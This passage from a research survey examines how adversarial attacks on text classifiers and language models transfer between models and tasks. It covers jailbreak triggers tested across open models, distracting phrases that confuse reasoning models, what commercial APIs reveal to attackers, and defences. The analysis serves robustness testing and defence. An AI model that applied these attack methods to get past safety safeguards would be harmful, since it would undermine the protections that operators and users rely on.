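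AddAny's search stops as soon as the target's answer shares no words with the right one. The resulting string may only just fool the target, so it may fail on a model that differs slightly. The strings also did more harm to models similar to the target. The average score was 42.6 on the other version of the same model and 55.3 on models of the other type, while the corresponding averages for AddSent were almost equal, at 35.2 and 36.6.

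When the target was of the other type, strings fitted to an ensemble also lowered its score by 6 to 10 points more than strings fitted to a single model. A string that exploits a quirk of only one member has less effect on the whole ensemble. SEP-Attack uses several stand-ins for the same reason.

AddAny and AddSent also add different kinds of text, so the table can't show that fitting alone made AddAny's strings transfer badly. Image attacks allow a cleaner test. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that attacked GPT-4o) compared attacks under the same limit on how much each pixel could change. The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues fooled the network it was computed on 49.2% of the time and seven other networks 28.5% of the time on average. Repeating the method in ten smaller steps raised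 the rate on the original network to 99.6% but lowered the average on the others to 19.6%.

However, a third attack in the same test reached 99.6% on its own network and 54.6% on the other seven. It corrects each gradient using gradients from slightly different images, so its edits depend less on how the network responds to one exact image. An attack that closely fits one network can therefore still transfer to others if it searches for edits that keep working under small changes. It is unknown whether the same approach would have helped AddAny transfer.

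AddOneSent lowered the F1 scores of all sixteen models Jia and Liang tested by between 20.0 and 33.6 points, although they had not run twelve of those models while developing their attacks. The sixteen include a simple logistic regression and many kinds of neural network. Two versions of Mnemonic Reader lost only 22.5 and 23.8 points, which Jia and Liang tentatively credit to a layer that relates distant parts of a passage to each other.

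This is strong evidence that the attack generalises across model designs. But all sixteen models were built for the same dataset, SQuAD, whose questions people wrote while looking at the paragraph. Matching words helps models answer such questions, and AddOneSent exploits models' reliance on this. The experiment can't show how models trained on other kinds of questions would perform.

### Two dialogue models under the same edits

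Niu and Bansal tested their edits on a second model of Ubuntu support chats, Reranking-RL, which they trained with a reward that discourages dull replies. They lowered the reward for a reply if the model was also likely to give it to an unrelated message, and lowered it further as that likelihood rose.

The table gives the percentage change in each score. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The first five edits succeed if the scores fall, and the last two succeed if the scores stay the same.

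| Edit | VHRED, activities | VHRED, entities | Reranking-RL, activities | Reranking-RL, entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Swap | +2.7%* | −2.8% | −3.2%* | −4.6%* |
| Stopword Dropout | −7.6%* | −2.3% | −2.8%* | +9.7%* |
| Data-Level Paraphrasing | −9.4%* | −9.7%* | −6.9%* | −17.7%* |
| Generative-Level Paraphrasing | −28.5%* | −29.5%* | −21.2%* | −29.5%* |
| Grammar Errors | −5.7%* | −12.2%* | −6.0%* | −12.9%* |
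| Add Negation | +2.0% | −2.8% | −1.1% | +1.6% |
| Antonym | −1.5% | +1.1% | +0.2% | −0.8% |

Five of the seven edits had the same result on VHRED and Reranking-RL. But swapping neighbouring words harmed only Reranking-RL, and deleting common words clearly harmed only VHRED. Niu and Bansal count Reranking-RL as robust to the deletions although its activity score fell significantly, perhaps because its entity score rose by more. They also compared the average of the conversation's embeddings before and after the deletions. The similarity was 0.61 for VHRED and 0.76 for Reranking-RL, so the same deletions changed VHRED's input more.

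Generated paraphrasing was the most reliable attack, but it sometimes dropped the name of the software under discussion. An edit that destroys information will appear to generalise widely because it changes the text's meaning, so its success is little evidence of weaknesses the models share.

### What the models have in common

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, tested which similarities between models make attacks transfer. They trained or adapted 63 classifiers of news items and film-review sentences, attacked each one by replacing words with synonyms, and then tried 500 texts that had fooled each classifier on the others.

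Some models are easier to fool than others, whatever the source of the text, so Yuan and colleagues measured a baseline for each target. They trained the target twice with the same settings but different random starting values, then measured how often texts that fooled one copy also fooled the other. They then changed one feature of the source model at a time and recorded how far the transfer rate fell below that baseline. The table gives the average fall in percentage points for a greedy attack and for Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack.

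| Feature that differs | News, greedy | News, genetic | Reviews, greedy | Reviews, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Word embeddings | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in all four columns, with tokenization at the top, but the size of the effect varies greatly. The genetic attack lost less than five points even when the tokenization changed, so the choice of search method can matter more than how similar the two models are.

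Tokenization probably matters because it determines how a change to the text is represented in the model. A word-level model stores a separate entry for every word and may have learned a poor one for a rare synonym, while a character-level model represents words using letters that appeared many times in training. In a small test of this, Niu and Bansal retrained VHRED on pieces of words, so that "showing" became "show" and "ing". The grammar errors they introduced had significantly lowered both of the original model's scores but had no significant effect on the retrained model.

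Transfer also depends on direction. On news items, texts made on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence, fooled models of the BERT family 19.0% of the time, while texts made on the BERT family fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. Yuan and colleagues found that the BERT models spread their attention over more words, which makes it harder to change their predictions by altering a few. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design would therefore do better to make the texts on the more robust model, at least in this pairing.

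### Rules drawn from the training data

Yuan and colleagues then tried to turn their attacks into fixed rules that anyone could apply without a model. Each rule says which word to replace with which synonym when the right label is, say, "positive". To find the rules, they used an ensemble of six models:

1. Take each training text and each word in it that has a permitted synonym.
2. Make that one replacement and measure how far the ensemble's score for the right label falls and its scores for wrong labels rise.
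3. Add up these changes and average them over every text with the same label where the same replacement is possible.

Suppose replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" moves the scores by a total of 2.0 in one positive review and 1.0 in another. The rule's strength is then 1.5. (The numbers are invented, but the rule is one of the researchers' own.) To attack a new text, the attacker applies the strongest matching rules first and continues until 30% of the words have changed, without ever querying the target.

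Yuan and colleagues also made rules without using any model, by counting words in the training data. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, compares how often a word appears with a label and how often it would do so by chance:

PMI(w, z) = log [p(w, z) / (p(w) · p(z))],

in its usual form. If 1% of reviews contain "brilliant" and half of all reviews are positive, chance would put the word in positive reviews 0.5% of the time. If the true figure is 0.9%, the ratio is 1.8 and the word is a sign of a positive review. In the film-review data, "brilliant" was associated with positive reviews and "brainy" only with negative ones. A classifier could learn that association even though the two words have similar meanings.

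These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | Queries per text | News, all 63 models | News, BERT | Reviews, all 63 models | Reviews, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from six models | 0 | 69.0% | 33.0% | 87.7% | 58.3% |
| Rules from word counts | 0 | 39.6% | 19.7% | 79.0% | 45.1% |
| Greedy attack | About 176 for news, 98 for reviews | 69.1% | 33.2% | 92.0% | 78.5% |
| Genetic attack | About 381 for news, 131 for reviews | 82.4% | 65.5% | 95.8% | 92.8% |

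On news items, the rules matched the greedy attack without any queries. Some of the texts they produced fooled all 63 models, including a news item in which "contract" replaced "cut". On film reviews, word counts alone achieved most of the effect that the six models did. These rules contain no information about any network, so much of what transfers must come from the training data.

The table does not establish that queries are useless. The genetic attack did much better on BERT than the rules did. An attacker using the rules also needs the correct label for each text and the targets' training data, or something close to it. Changing 30% of the words is a heavy edit, and some replacements, such as "average" to "mediocre", alter the tone of a review. The six models used to find the rules also came from the pool of 63, although they could raise the pool's average only slightly.

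Models depend on these shortcuts to different extents. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues attacked three small networks with the five words most strongly associated with a label in a set of film-review sentences. The words fooled an LSTM 10% to 20% of the time and a convolutional network 10% to 50% of the time. They never fooled a network with a single self-attention layer, the component on which transformers are built. Li and colleagues suggest that such a layer processes each word in relation to all the others, so one word has less influence.

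### Triggers called universal

A universal trigger can go in front of any text, whereas a rule needs a matching word in the text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used HotFlip's gradient estimate, averaged over a batch of texts, to find short strings of tokens that push a model towards a chosen wrong answer whatever the rest of the input contains. When a model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a trigger lowered its accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on the pairs where it does follow.

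"Universal" here means that the trigger works on many inputs to one model. Wallace and colleagues separately report that their triggers transferred to other models on every task they considered. Their analysis linked the triggers for sentence pairs to biases in the dataset, which would help explain why models trained on it share the weakness.

Later work found more examples of transfer. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) made natural-looking triggers on an LSTM and lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) took a trigger that Wallace and colleagues had made for GPT-2, used it unchanged on the language model OPT-350M, and again got offensive text. That test covered only one trigger and one new model, so it doesn't show how often such transfer happens.

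Li and colleagues tested triggers on networks with three kinds of pretrained embeddings. They kept the embeddings fixed while training each classifier, so that any weakness in the embeddings would remain. They divided each transferred trigger's success rate by that of a trigger made on the target.

On Yelp reviews, a trigger made on an LSTM with FastText embeddings reached 80% and 42% of the direct attack's success on two other networks with the same embeddings, and between 0% and 20% on three networks with GloVe embeddings. On film-review sentences, by contrast, the FastText trigger reached 70% to 100% of the direct attack's success on the GloVe networks, but only 2% to 12% on networks with BERT embeddings.

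Li and colleagues conclude that embeddings affect transfer more than architecture does, and they point out that Yuan and colleagues found the opposite. The disagreement is partly about how to classify BERT. Li and colleagues treated it as an embedding and compared it with others as different as GloVe, although BERT also differs in its tokenization and much else. Yuan and colleagues treated BERT as a separate architecture, so their embedding comparison covered only simpler word embeddings. Classification doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because triggers also transferred poorly on Yelp between FastText and GloVe, which are both simple word embeddings.

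The normalised rates can also be misleading when the direct attack is weak. One trigger had a normalised rate of 156% on a BERT-based network, but the direct attack had fooled that network only 16% of the time.

### Language models and shared representations

The largest tests of transfer between language models involve triggers meant to make them break their safety rules. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tried such triggers on 13 open models and found no consistent transfer. Triggers made on either the 7-billion or the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2's chat model failed on the other. On average, the triggers had no effect on several models trained with human or automated preferences between answers. Models trained only to imitate good answers were more susceptible.

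Part of this failure occurred before any transfer, because triggers made directly on the larger Llama 2 model raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Meade and colleagues reproduced an earlier team's transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They say that transferable triggers for the resistant models may exist, and that their experiments show how hard it is to find them reliably with one search method.

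These attacks also have to meet a stricter standard of success than attacks on classifiers. An attacker who wants a review misclassified succeeds with any wrong label, but a safety trigger has to make a model give a particular kind of answer that it was trained to refuse. The low transfer rates are good evidence that the triggers are not universal, but weaker evidence about attacks that only need to cause a mistake.

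*AnchorRep* (2026) ran similar tests on 19 models. Triggers made on a Mistral model succeeded 69% of the time on that model and between 0% and 72% of the time on the others. Within families of related models, triggers transferred better between models with similar internal representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes a text. The correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.78 over 32 pairs of models, and 0.91 without Hermes-2. The representations of Hermes-2 closely resemble those of the other Mistral models, yet the Mistral triggers succeeded on it only 12% of the time.

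*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) proposes a way to compare two models' representations even when the models use lists of different lengths. The method gives both models the same prompts and finds each prompt's nearest neighbours within each model. If seven of a prompt's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other, the overlap for that prompt is 70%. Under the paper's hypothesis, attacks transfer more often between models with greater overlap. The paper also draws on the idea that models trained in different ways are converging on similar representations. If both ideas are right, transfer should become easier as models converge, unless training for robustness prevents it.

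Similar representations are not strictly necessary, though. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) explains why with two networks that give identical outputs but represent their inputs differently. Let the first network turn an input *x* into a list of numbers h(x) and compute the score

f(x) = w · h(x).

The second network rotates both the list and the weights by the same rotation Q. Rotating two lists together doesn't change their dot product, so

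(Qw) · (Qh(x)) = w · h(x).

The two networks agree on every input, so any text that fools one must fool the other. But suppose the attacker could change the internal list directly, by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers the first network's score fastest. That score would fall by ε‖w‖. The same change made inside the second network would lower its score by only

ε‖w‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. If the rotation is random and the lists have thousands of entries, θ will usually be close to 90 degrees and the effect close to zero.

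The paper reports the same contrast in real language models, where textual attacks on safety rules can transfer but attacks that adjust the numbers inside the model typically don't. The distinction also applies to GBDA, which searches over blends of embeddings. Each blend is specific to one model, but the words the attacker draws from the table are ordinary input for any model, which is why Guo and colleagues could try them on BERT. A textual attack can therefore transfer between models with different internals, and how often it does depends on how similarly the two models respond to the altered text.

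### Distracting phrases for reasoning models

An attacker may also want to avoid searching for attacks on a reasoning model, which is slow and expensive to run because it writes out long chains of steps before it answers. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, then tested the attacks they found on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same lineage.

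GPT-4o added words before or after each of 1,618 maths questions that V3 had answered correctly, and revised them for up to 20 rounds until V3 made a mistake. This worked on 574 questions, and 114 of the altered questions also produced wrong answers from R1, a transfer rate of about 20%. People who checked the successes on R1 found that only 60% of the altered questions kept their original meaning, and that R1 had made a real error on about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 genuine adversarial examples, or 3% of the original 1,618 questions.

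Rajeev and colleagues then picked out three phrases that don't depend on the question:

- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

They added each of the three phrases to 225 new problems. R1 made errors 1.5% of the time without the phrases, and at least one of the three caused an error 4.5% of the time. The claim that the phrases triple the error rate comes from this comparison, which sets three attempts against what appears to be one. If R1's ordinary errors were independent, three attempts without the phrases would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems. Even so, the tripled rate greatly overstates the effect of a phrase.

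The results for single phrases are more informative. The question about 175 doubled R1's error rate, adding three or four mistakes in 225 problems. The fact about cats appears to have had no effect on R1, although according to the paper's summary it more than doubles the chance of an error. On a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the three phrases raised the error rate by between 24% and 94%.

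Rajeev and colleagues found larger effects on the length of answers. With the phrases added, 28.0% of R1's answers and 26.4% of OpenAI o1's were more than 1.5 times their original length. Longer answers make a model slower and more expensive to use, even when they are correct. However, they reported no comparison with repeated runs on unaltered questions, so some of the extra length may be normal variation.

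The phrases are pure-model-agnostic with respect to o1 but not R1, because Rajeev and colleagues chose them from questions that had already fooled R1. The only results on o1 concern length, so the experiment gives no evidence that the phrases cause wrong answers in a model from another family. All of these models predate the current generation.

### From one task to another

The easiest test of whether attacks generalise across tasks is to use a different dataset for the same task. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* generated triggers using a classifier of film-review sentences, then applied them to a classifier trained on full IMDB reviews, whose accuracy fell by 18% to 34%. Both datasets contain opinions about films, so the two classifiers had probably learned many of the same associations between words and labels.

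Yuan and colleagues made a larger change of task, from classifying single texts to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their new rules had success rates of 68.4% to 73.8% against three models that weren't used to find them. TextFooler, using about 24 queries per example, had success rates of 67.7% to 75.8% against the same models. Yuan and colleagues' method worked on the new task, but they had to repeat all of it with new data, labels and models, from training the pool of models to extracting the rules.

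Typing errors need no such preparation. An attacker can misspell words in a request for translation, a maths problem or a question about a passage, and in earlier tests such errors lowered accuracy on all three. They generalise across tasks because they exploit only the written form of the language. This also limits them, since a model that has learned to interpret misspelled words correctly will usually do so in every task, except where the error is in a number.

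The hardest test is a task in which the model hardly uses the language. Niu and Bansal tried their edits on DynoNet, a model for a game between two agents. Each agent has a private list of entries, with details such as schools and companies. The two lists have exactly one entry in common, which the agents must find by talking. On each turn, an agent either sends a message or selects an entry as a guess, which the other agent can see. Wrong guesses are allowed, and the main score is the share of games completed.

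None of the edits that had worked on the Ubuntu models was effective on DynoNet. To find out why, Niu and Bansal replaced the messages with increasingly obvious nonsense:

| Messages between the agents | Games completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94% | 16.06 |
| Random words | 82% | 22.87 |
| Random words, but with the names of entities kept | 95% | 17.19 |
| Names replaced with misleading ones | 77% | 24.11 |

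The agents completed 82% of games without any meaningful messages, because they could learn from each other's guesses. Replacing every word except the names with nonsense did not hurt performance. Swapped words, paraphrases and grammar errors could hardly have fooled a model whose output did not depend on the words they changed.

Niu and Bansal did not run their negation and antonym edits on DynoNet. They reasoned that if random words made no difference, these edits wouldn't either. But on the Ubuntu chats, they had counted an unchanged score after a negation as a success for the attack. By that standard, DynoNet is extremely over-stable. Its insensitivity to language makes it look robust when an edit preserves the meaning and defective when an edit reverses it, so whether the attacks generalised to DynoNet depends on whether the tester is looking for over-sensitivity or over-stability.

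The misleading names were the only change that hurt the agents more than random words did. Niu and Bansal designed this attack for the game, replacing each name in an agent's message with one from the other agent's list that did not belong to the shared entry. They did not need DynoNet's parameters or outputs, but they did need both private lists and the right answer, which a single participant in the conversation would not have.

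## Choosing the access assumption in robustness tests and defences

Every robustness test depends on an assumption about what the attacker can access, and a good result is little evidence of robustness against attackers with more access. The attacker who misled DynoNet, for example, had both agents' private lists.

### What each kind of test can show

The test that takes the least work gives every model the same set of altered inputs. The tester makes the set once, checks that the right answers still hold, and reuses it. Since all the models read the same texts, differences in their scores come from the models. Jia and Liang's AddOneSent test shows that models can rank differently on altered inputs. On ordinary questions, the ReasoNet ensemble came first of sixteen models with an F1 score of 81.1, and the single version of Mnemonic Reader came seventh with 78.5. With the same distracting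 sentences added for every model, Mnemonic Reader came first with 56.0 and the ReasoNet ensemble fell to fifth with 49.8. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) takes the same approach, using surface edits chosen in advance instead of an automated attack on each model.

A fixed test set can reveal only the faults its makers thought of, and developers can train their models on it. A probing test searches for new errors in each model, so it estimates what a determined user could do with a given number of queries. A white-box test searches for the worst case, but a poor gradient search can miss it.

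These attackers' success rates can differ greatly. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, gives an example with a limit of 10,000 queries. The best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that read the scores for every label succeeded almost every time. A tester who assumed label-only access would have reported that the classifier resisted 80% of attacks, and that figure would no longer have held if the service later began to return scores.

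### Four axes in place of three kinds

Suya and colleagues sorted 164 attacks, from work published between 2014 and 2023, by four features of the attacker's position:

- **Queries:** whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final input.
- **Detail of the output:** the label alone, scores for the few most likely labels, or scores for every label.
- **Quality of the attacker's data:** whether it has no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the kind of data the target learned from.
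- **Quantity of the attacker's data:** whether there is enough to train a useful model.

They also record whether the attacker has a pretrained model, because a model that somebody else released can carry information about data the attacker never saw.

This scheme covers only black-box attackers, so it excludes model-aware attacks. The first axis roughly separates pure-model-agnostic attackers from half-model-agnostic ones, and the other three divide those groups further. For example, a spammer who misspells words at random and one who trains a substitute model on the target's training data are both pure-model-agnostic, but the second has far more information about the target.

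The axes give 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. One gap they consider especially relevant in practice is an attacker who has plenty of data that only loosely resembles the target's. They also found just one attack designed for services that return scores for a few top labels, although many real services do this. Their survey covers only images, so the gaps in research on text may be different.

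### Comparisons under unequal assumptions

Suya and colleagues found that papers often compare a new attack with older ones that assume less access. One such paper introduced ODS-RGF, which uses queries and stand-in models, and reported that it needed fewer queries than the Square Attack, which uses no stand-ins. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four stand-ins. They used the stand-ins to make adversarial images, tried these on the target, and ran the Square Attack only on the images that had failed.

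| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF with four stand-ins | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack with the same stand-ins | 100% | 117 |

With equal resources, the older attack needed less than a tenth of the queries that ODS-RGF did.

An attack that uses more of the target's output can be weaker than one that uses less. When the target returned its top label and that label's score, Suya and colleagues' new attack beat the previous best for that setting, but a label-only attack, which ignored the score, mostly beat both. A tester who assumes score access should therefore run label-only attacks as well.

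Testers must also decide when to stop a transfer attack. Researchers usually run every attack on the stand-in for the same number of steps, though some attacks take much longer per step than others. When Suya and colleagues let one fast attack continue, its success rate on the target rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it still finished in less time than a slower attack needed for 40 steps. The attacks fooled the stand-ins almost at once, so stopping then would have badly underestimated their success on the target. But against a target trained to resist attacks, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the attack kept making progress on the stand-in.

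Suya and colleagues recommend running each attack until its success on the target levels off, and comparing attacks by computing time. Finding that point requires the target's answers, which a tester can see but a pure-model-agnostic attacker can't. The test therefore measures what such an attacker could achieve with a lucky choice of stopping point.

### Three text systems on the axes

Three text systems illustrate the axes. The first is Perspective, the toxicity service that Gil and colleagues attacked using a stand-in. The second is an invented but ordinary case in which a company trains an open-weight model on its own support tickets and shows customers only the department each ticket goes to. The third is a current commercial language model used as a classifier.

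| Target | Queries before the final input | Output the attacker uses | Attacker's data | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, as Gil and colleagues attacked it | None | None | 160,000 comments chosen to resemble the target's data | None needed, since they trained their own stand-in |
| Private version of an open-weight model | As many tickets as a customer can plausibly send | A label | The customer's own few tickets | The published model that the company started from |
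| GPT-6 Astra used as a classifier | As many as the account's limits allow | Text | Plenty of public text, with unknown overlap | Open-weight models from other developers |

The three categories fit the second case poorly. The attacker doesn't have the private model's weights, so the attack isn't model-aware. If a customer sends trial tickets, the attack is half-model-agnostic, whether or not the customer knows which published model the company started from. A customer who does know can compute gradients on the published model and use the queries to correct for the company's changes. The published model has the same tokenizer and usually the same architecture as the private one, and Yuan and colleagues found that differences in these two features reduced transfer the most.

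Suya and colleagues' axes describe this case better, but not completely. They cover the attacker's pretrained model, rated by the data used to train it, but omit the fact that the target began as a copy of that model, which may be the attacker's greatest advantage. A company testing such a system should give its simulated attacker the published weights, even if it keeps its own version secret.

### What OpenAI's services return

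The third case depends on what the service returns. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not return log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to tokens). It also doesn't let users change the settings that control how random its answers are. An attacker therefore has label-only access and can't make the answers more repeatable, which Guo and colleagues did when they tested LBA on language models. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page whose example uses the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, describes the output as text or JSON, a structured data format.

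Some older OpenAI models returned log probabilities. In a post on the company's developer forum, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirmed that a request for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1 nano worked. In another post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got log probabilities from those two models with reasoning switched off. A third post, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". So label-only attacks are a more realistic test than TextFooler for OpenAI's reasoning models.

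Other companies make their own choices about access, which can vary between interfaces. An undated reply to Jiri_Podivin in the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* explains that Gemini did not return log probabilities through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply doesn't cover Google's other interfaces.

Different parts of one product can also reveal different amounts of information. Since June 2026, developers have been able to request scores from OpenAI's moderation system along with a model's answer. Someone testing the moderation system would have to assume that an attacker can see those scores, even when the model itself returns only text.

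OpenAI is also ending self-serve fine-tuning, which lets customers train their own versions of its models. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers won't be able to start new training, including training on perturbed text as a defence.

Query limits are looser than they may seem. OpenAI returns an error when an account's traffic rises too fast, but it automatically moves accounts to higher usage tiers as they buy more credit. GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens, so a thousand 100-token queries would cost one cent, excluding the answers. One of OpenAI's interfaces also accepts up to 400 questions in a single request, so a user can get more answers than a limit on requests would suggest.

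Tests on commercial services also go out of date. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. After that, researchers will need special access to check the attack rates that Wang, Liang and colleagues reported for those models. They can, however, run a fixed set of altered texts directly on the replacement model.

### Hiding scores and adding randomness

Anyone who defends a model by withholding its scores assumes that the attacker needs them. An experiment by Gietz and Kalita (2024), in *MaskPure*, shows how much this assumption can matter. Their defence makes 11 copies of each text, blanks out 30% of the words in each copy at random, and has a language model fill the gaps, which is meant to remove the attacker's edits from most copies. It then classifies all the copies and combines the results.

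There are several ways to combine the classifier's predictions on the copies. In an example with five copies and two labels, the classifier gives the first label probabilities of 0.90, 0.76, 1.00, 0.81 and 0.16. Averaging these gives the first label a score of 0.726. Counting votes gives it 0.80, because it wins on four of the five copies. The third method also counts votes but reports only the winner, with a score of 1. The table shows a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG News under two attacks that use the scores, TextFooler and DeepWordBug, which misspells words.

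| What the attacker sees | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, with no defence | 37.1% | 16.5% |
| Average score over the copies | 68.9% | 53.5% |
| Share of votes | 79.2% | 69.3% |
| Winner only | 87.8% | 84.0% |

The last two methods count votes the same way, so they choose the same label apart from chance differences in the blanking. Nearly all of the extra 14.7 points under TextFooler must therefore come from hiding the vote share. When the score stays at 1 until the label flips, TextFooler can't use it to tell which word changes are bringing it closer to a flip.

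Gietz and Kalita did not test a label-only attack, which wouldn't have needed the vote share. They acknowledge that vote-based defences mislead the usual greedy searches and that researchers need attacks better suited to them. The 84.0% therefore measures how well the defence resists attackers who depend on scores. Raina and colleagues similarly gained accuracy by distorting a classifier's confidence, then lost it when the attacker adapted.

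The same paper offers a mathematical guarantee, which would be more valuable than any of these tests because it would hold whatever the attacker knew. If an attacker changes *d* of the *j* words in a text, and each copy keeps *k* of the words, the chance that at least one changed word survives in a copy is

Δ = 1 − C(j − d, k) / C(j, k),

where C(j, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *j*. Let *p* be the probability that a random copy of the original text gets the right label. The attacker can lower it by at most βΔ, where β is the probability of the right label among copies in which one of the words the attacker will change survives. The right label is safe if

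p − βΔ > 0.5.

In practice, the tester estimates a lower limit for *p* from many random copies, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

For a single changed word, 1 − Δ is the share of words that the defence blanks out, *m*. Gietz and Kalita approximate β by *p*, which turns the condition into p · m > 0.5. A classifier can meet this condition only if the defence blanks out more than half the words. Yet they report a typical guarantee of one word at 10% and 30% blanking, which doesn't follow from the formula. The test results in the table above used 30% blanking, so the formula gives them no guarantee.

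Randomness alone may protect very little. SAFER, an earlier defence, classifies many copies of a text, each with random synonym changes. Gietz and Kalita list its accuracy as 78.4% on AG News under DeepWordBug. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a BERT classifier of film-review sentences had 7.6% accuracy under TextFooler with SAFER and 6.3% without it. The texts and attacks differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither figure measures SAFER's robustness in general.

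Wang and colleagues' own defence removes the strongest direction of variation from a model's representation of each text. It raised BERT's accuracy in the same test to 30.4%, but it raised the newer Qwen2.5's accuracy only from 5.7% to 9.1%. They used three attacks that all rely on the target's scores, and they chose well-established attacks partly because the testing software supports few newer ones.

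Rate limits are designed for attackers who need many queries. They do nothing against a text prepared entirely on a stand-in model, and little against a query-efficient probing attack such as LBA.

### Training on perturbed text

Training on perturbed text assumes the developer knows what kind of edit the attacker will make. Jia and Liang retrained the single BiDAF model on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples with AddSent's distracting sentences. They used these sentences uncorrected because paying people to correct one for every training example would have cost too much. They then tested the model on AddSent and on AddSentMod, a slightly changed version that puts the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and uses different fake answers.

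In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) repeated the experiment on a stronger model, BSAE. They also tried more varied training data, with distractors at random positions and fake answers drawn from the whole training set. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Extra training data | Ordinary questions | AddSent | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | None | 75.8 | 34.8 | 34.3 |
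| BiDAF | AddSent | 75.1 | 70.4 | 39.2 |
| BSAE | None | 84.7 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| BSAE | AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 46.9 |
| BSAE | Varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.1 |

Jia and Liang suggest that BiDAF had learned only to ignore the last sentence and reject AddSent's usual fake answers. A developer who tested the model only on AddSent would have thought the problem almost solved.

Wang and Bansal tested the two shortcuts separately, and the distractor's position mattered much more than the fake answers. A model trained with every distractor at the end scored 79.5 when the test distractors were also at the end and 52.0 when they were at the start. A model trained with distractors in random positions but with the usual fake answers lost only about four points when those answers were changed.

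The varied training clearly worked better, though it lowered the score on ordinary questions by about one point. Also giving the model information about which words were synonyms or antonyms almost eliminated that drop. All the tests used distractors built by AddSent's recipe, so they show that the model no longer relied on position or on a few fake answers, but not how it would handle AddAny's strings of gibberish.

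Niu and Bansal got more encouraging results with dialogue models. For edits that should leave the reply unchanged, they trained the model to give the original human reply to the altered message. For edits that should change the reply, they added a penalty:

max(0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s)).

*t* is the original reply, *s* is the original message and *a* is the altered message. With M set to 0.1, the penalty disappears once the reply is about 11% more likely after the original message than after the altered one. This teaches the model to treat "install" and "don't install" differently.

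These are VHRED's F1 scores for technical verbs. Before the extra training, it scored 5.94 on unaltered chats.

| Edit used in training | Altered chats, before | Altered chats, after | Unaltered chats, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Swap | 6.10 | 6.47 | 6.42 |
| Stopword Dropout | 5.49 | 6.23 | 6.29 |
| Data-Level Paraphrasing | 5.38 | 6.39 | 6.32 |
| Generative-Level Paraphrasing | 4.25 | 5.89 | 6.11 |
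| Grammar Errors | 5.60 | 5.93 | 6.05 |
| Add Negation (lower is better on altered chats) | 6.06 | 5.01 | 6.07 |
| Antonym (lower is better on altered chats) | 5.85 | 5.43 | 5.98 |

Training helped against every edit. Training on each of the first four also significantly improved scores on unaltered chats, and training on the first five together raised the score to 6.74. Human raters preferred that combined model's replies to the original model's by 49% to 28%. But they leaned towards the original over two of the models trained on a single edit, by 41% to 37% for data-level paraphrases and 41% to 34% for negations.

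Training VHRED on Random Swap improved the model, even though Random Swap had not worked as an attack on it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from extra training on more varied text rather than from repairing a weakness. Niu and Bansal also tested each model on the kind of edit it had trained on, though with different chats. Their results are compatible with Jia and Liang's. Both teams found that a model can learn to handle a familiar perturbation, but only Jia and Liang tested what happened when the perturbation changed, using AddSentMod.

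Adding more examples of the same attack to the training data has diminishing returns. Wang, Xiao and colleagues expanded a training set of film-review sentences with up to four adversarial versions of each. BERT generally became more robust as the set grew, but the gains levelled off at around four to five times the original size.

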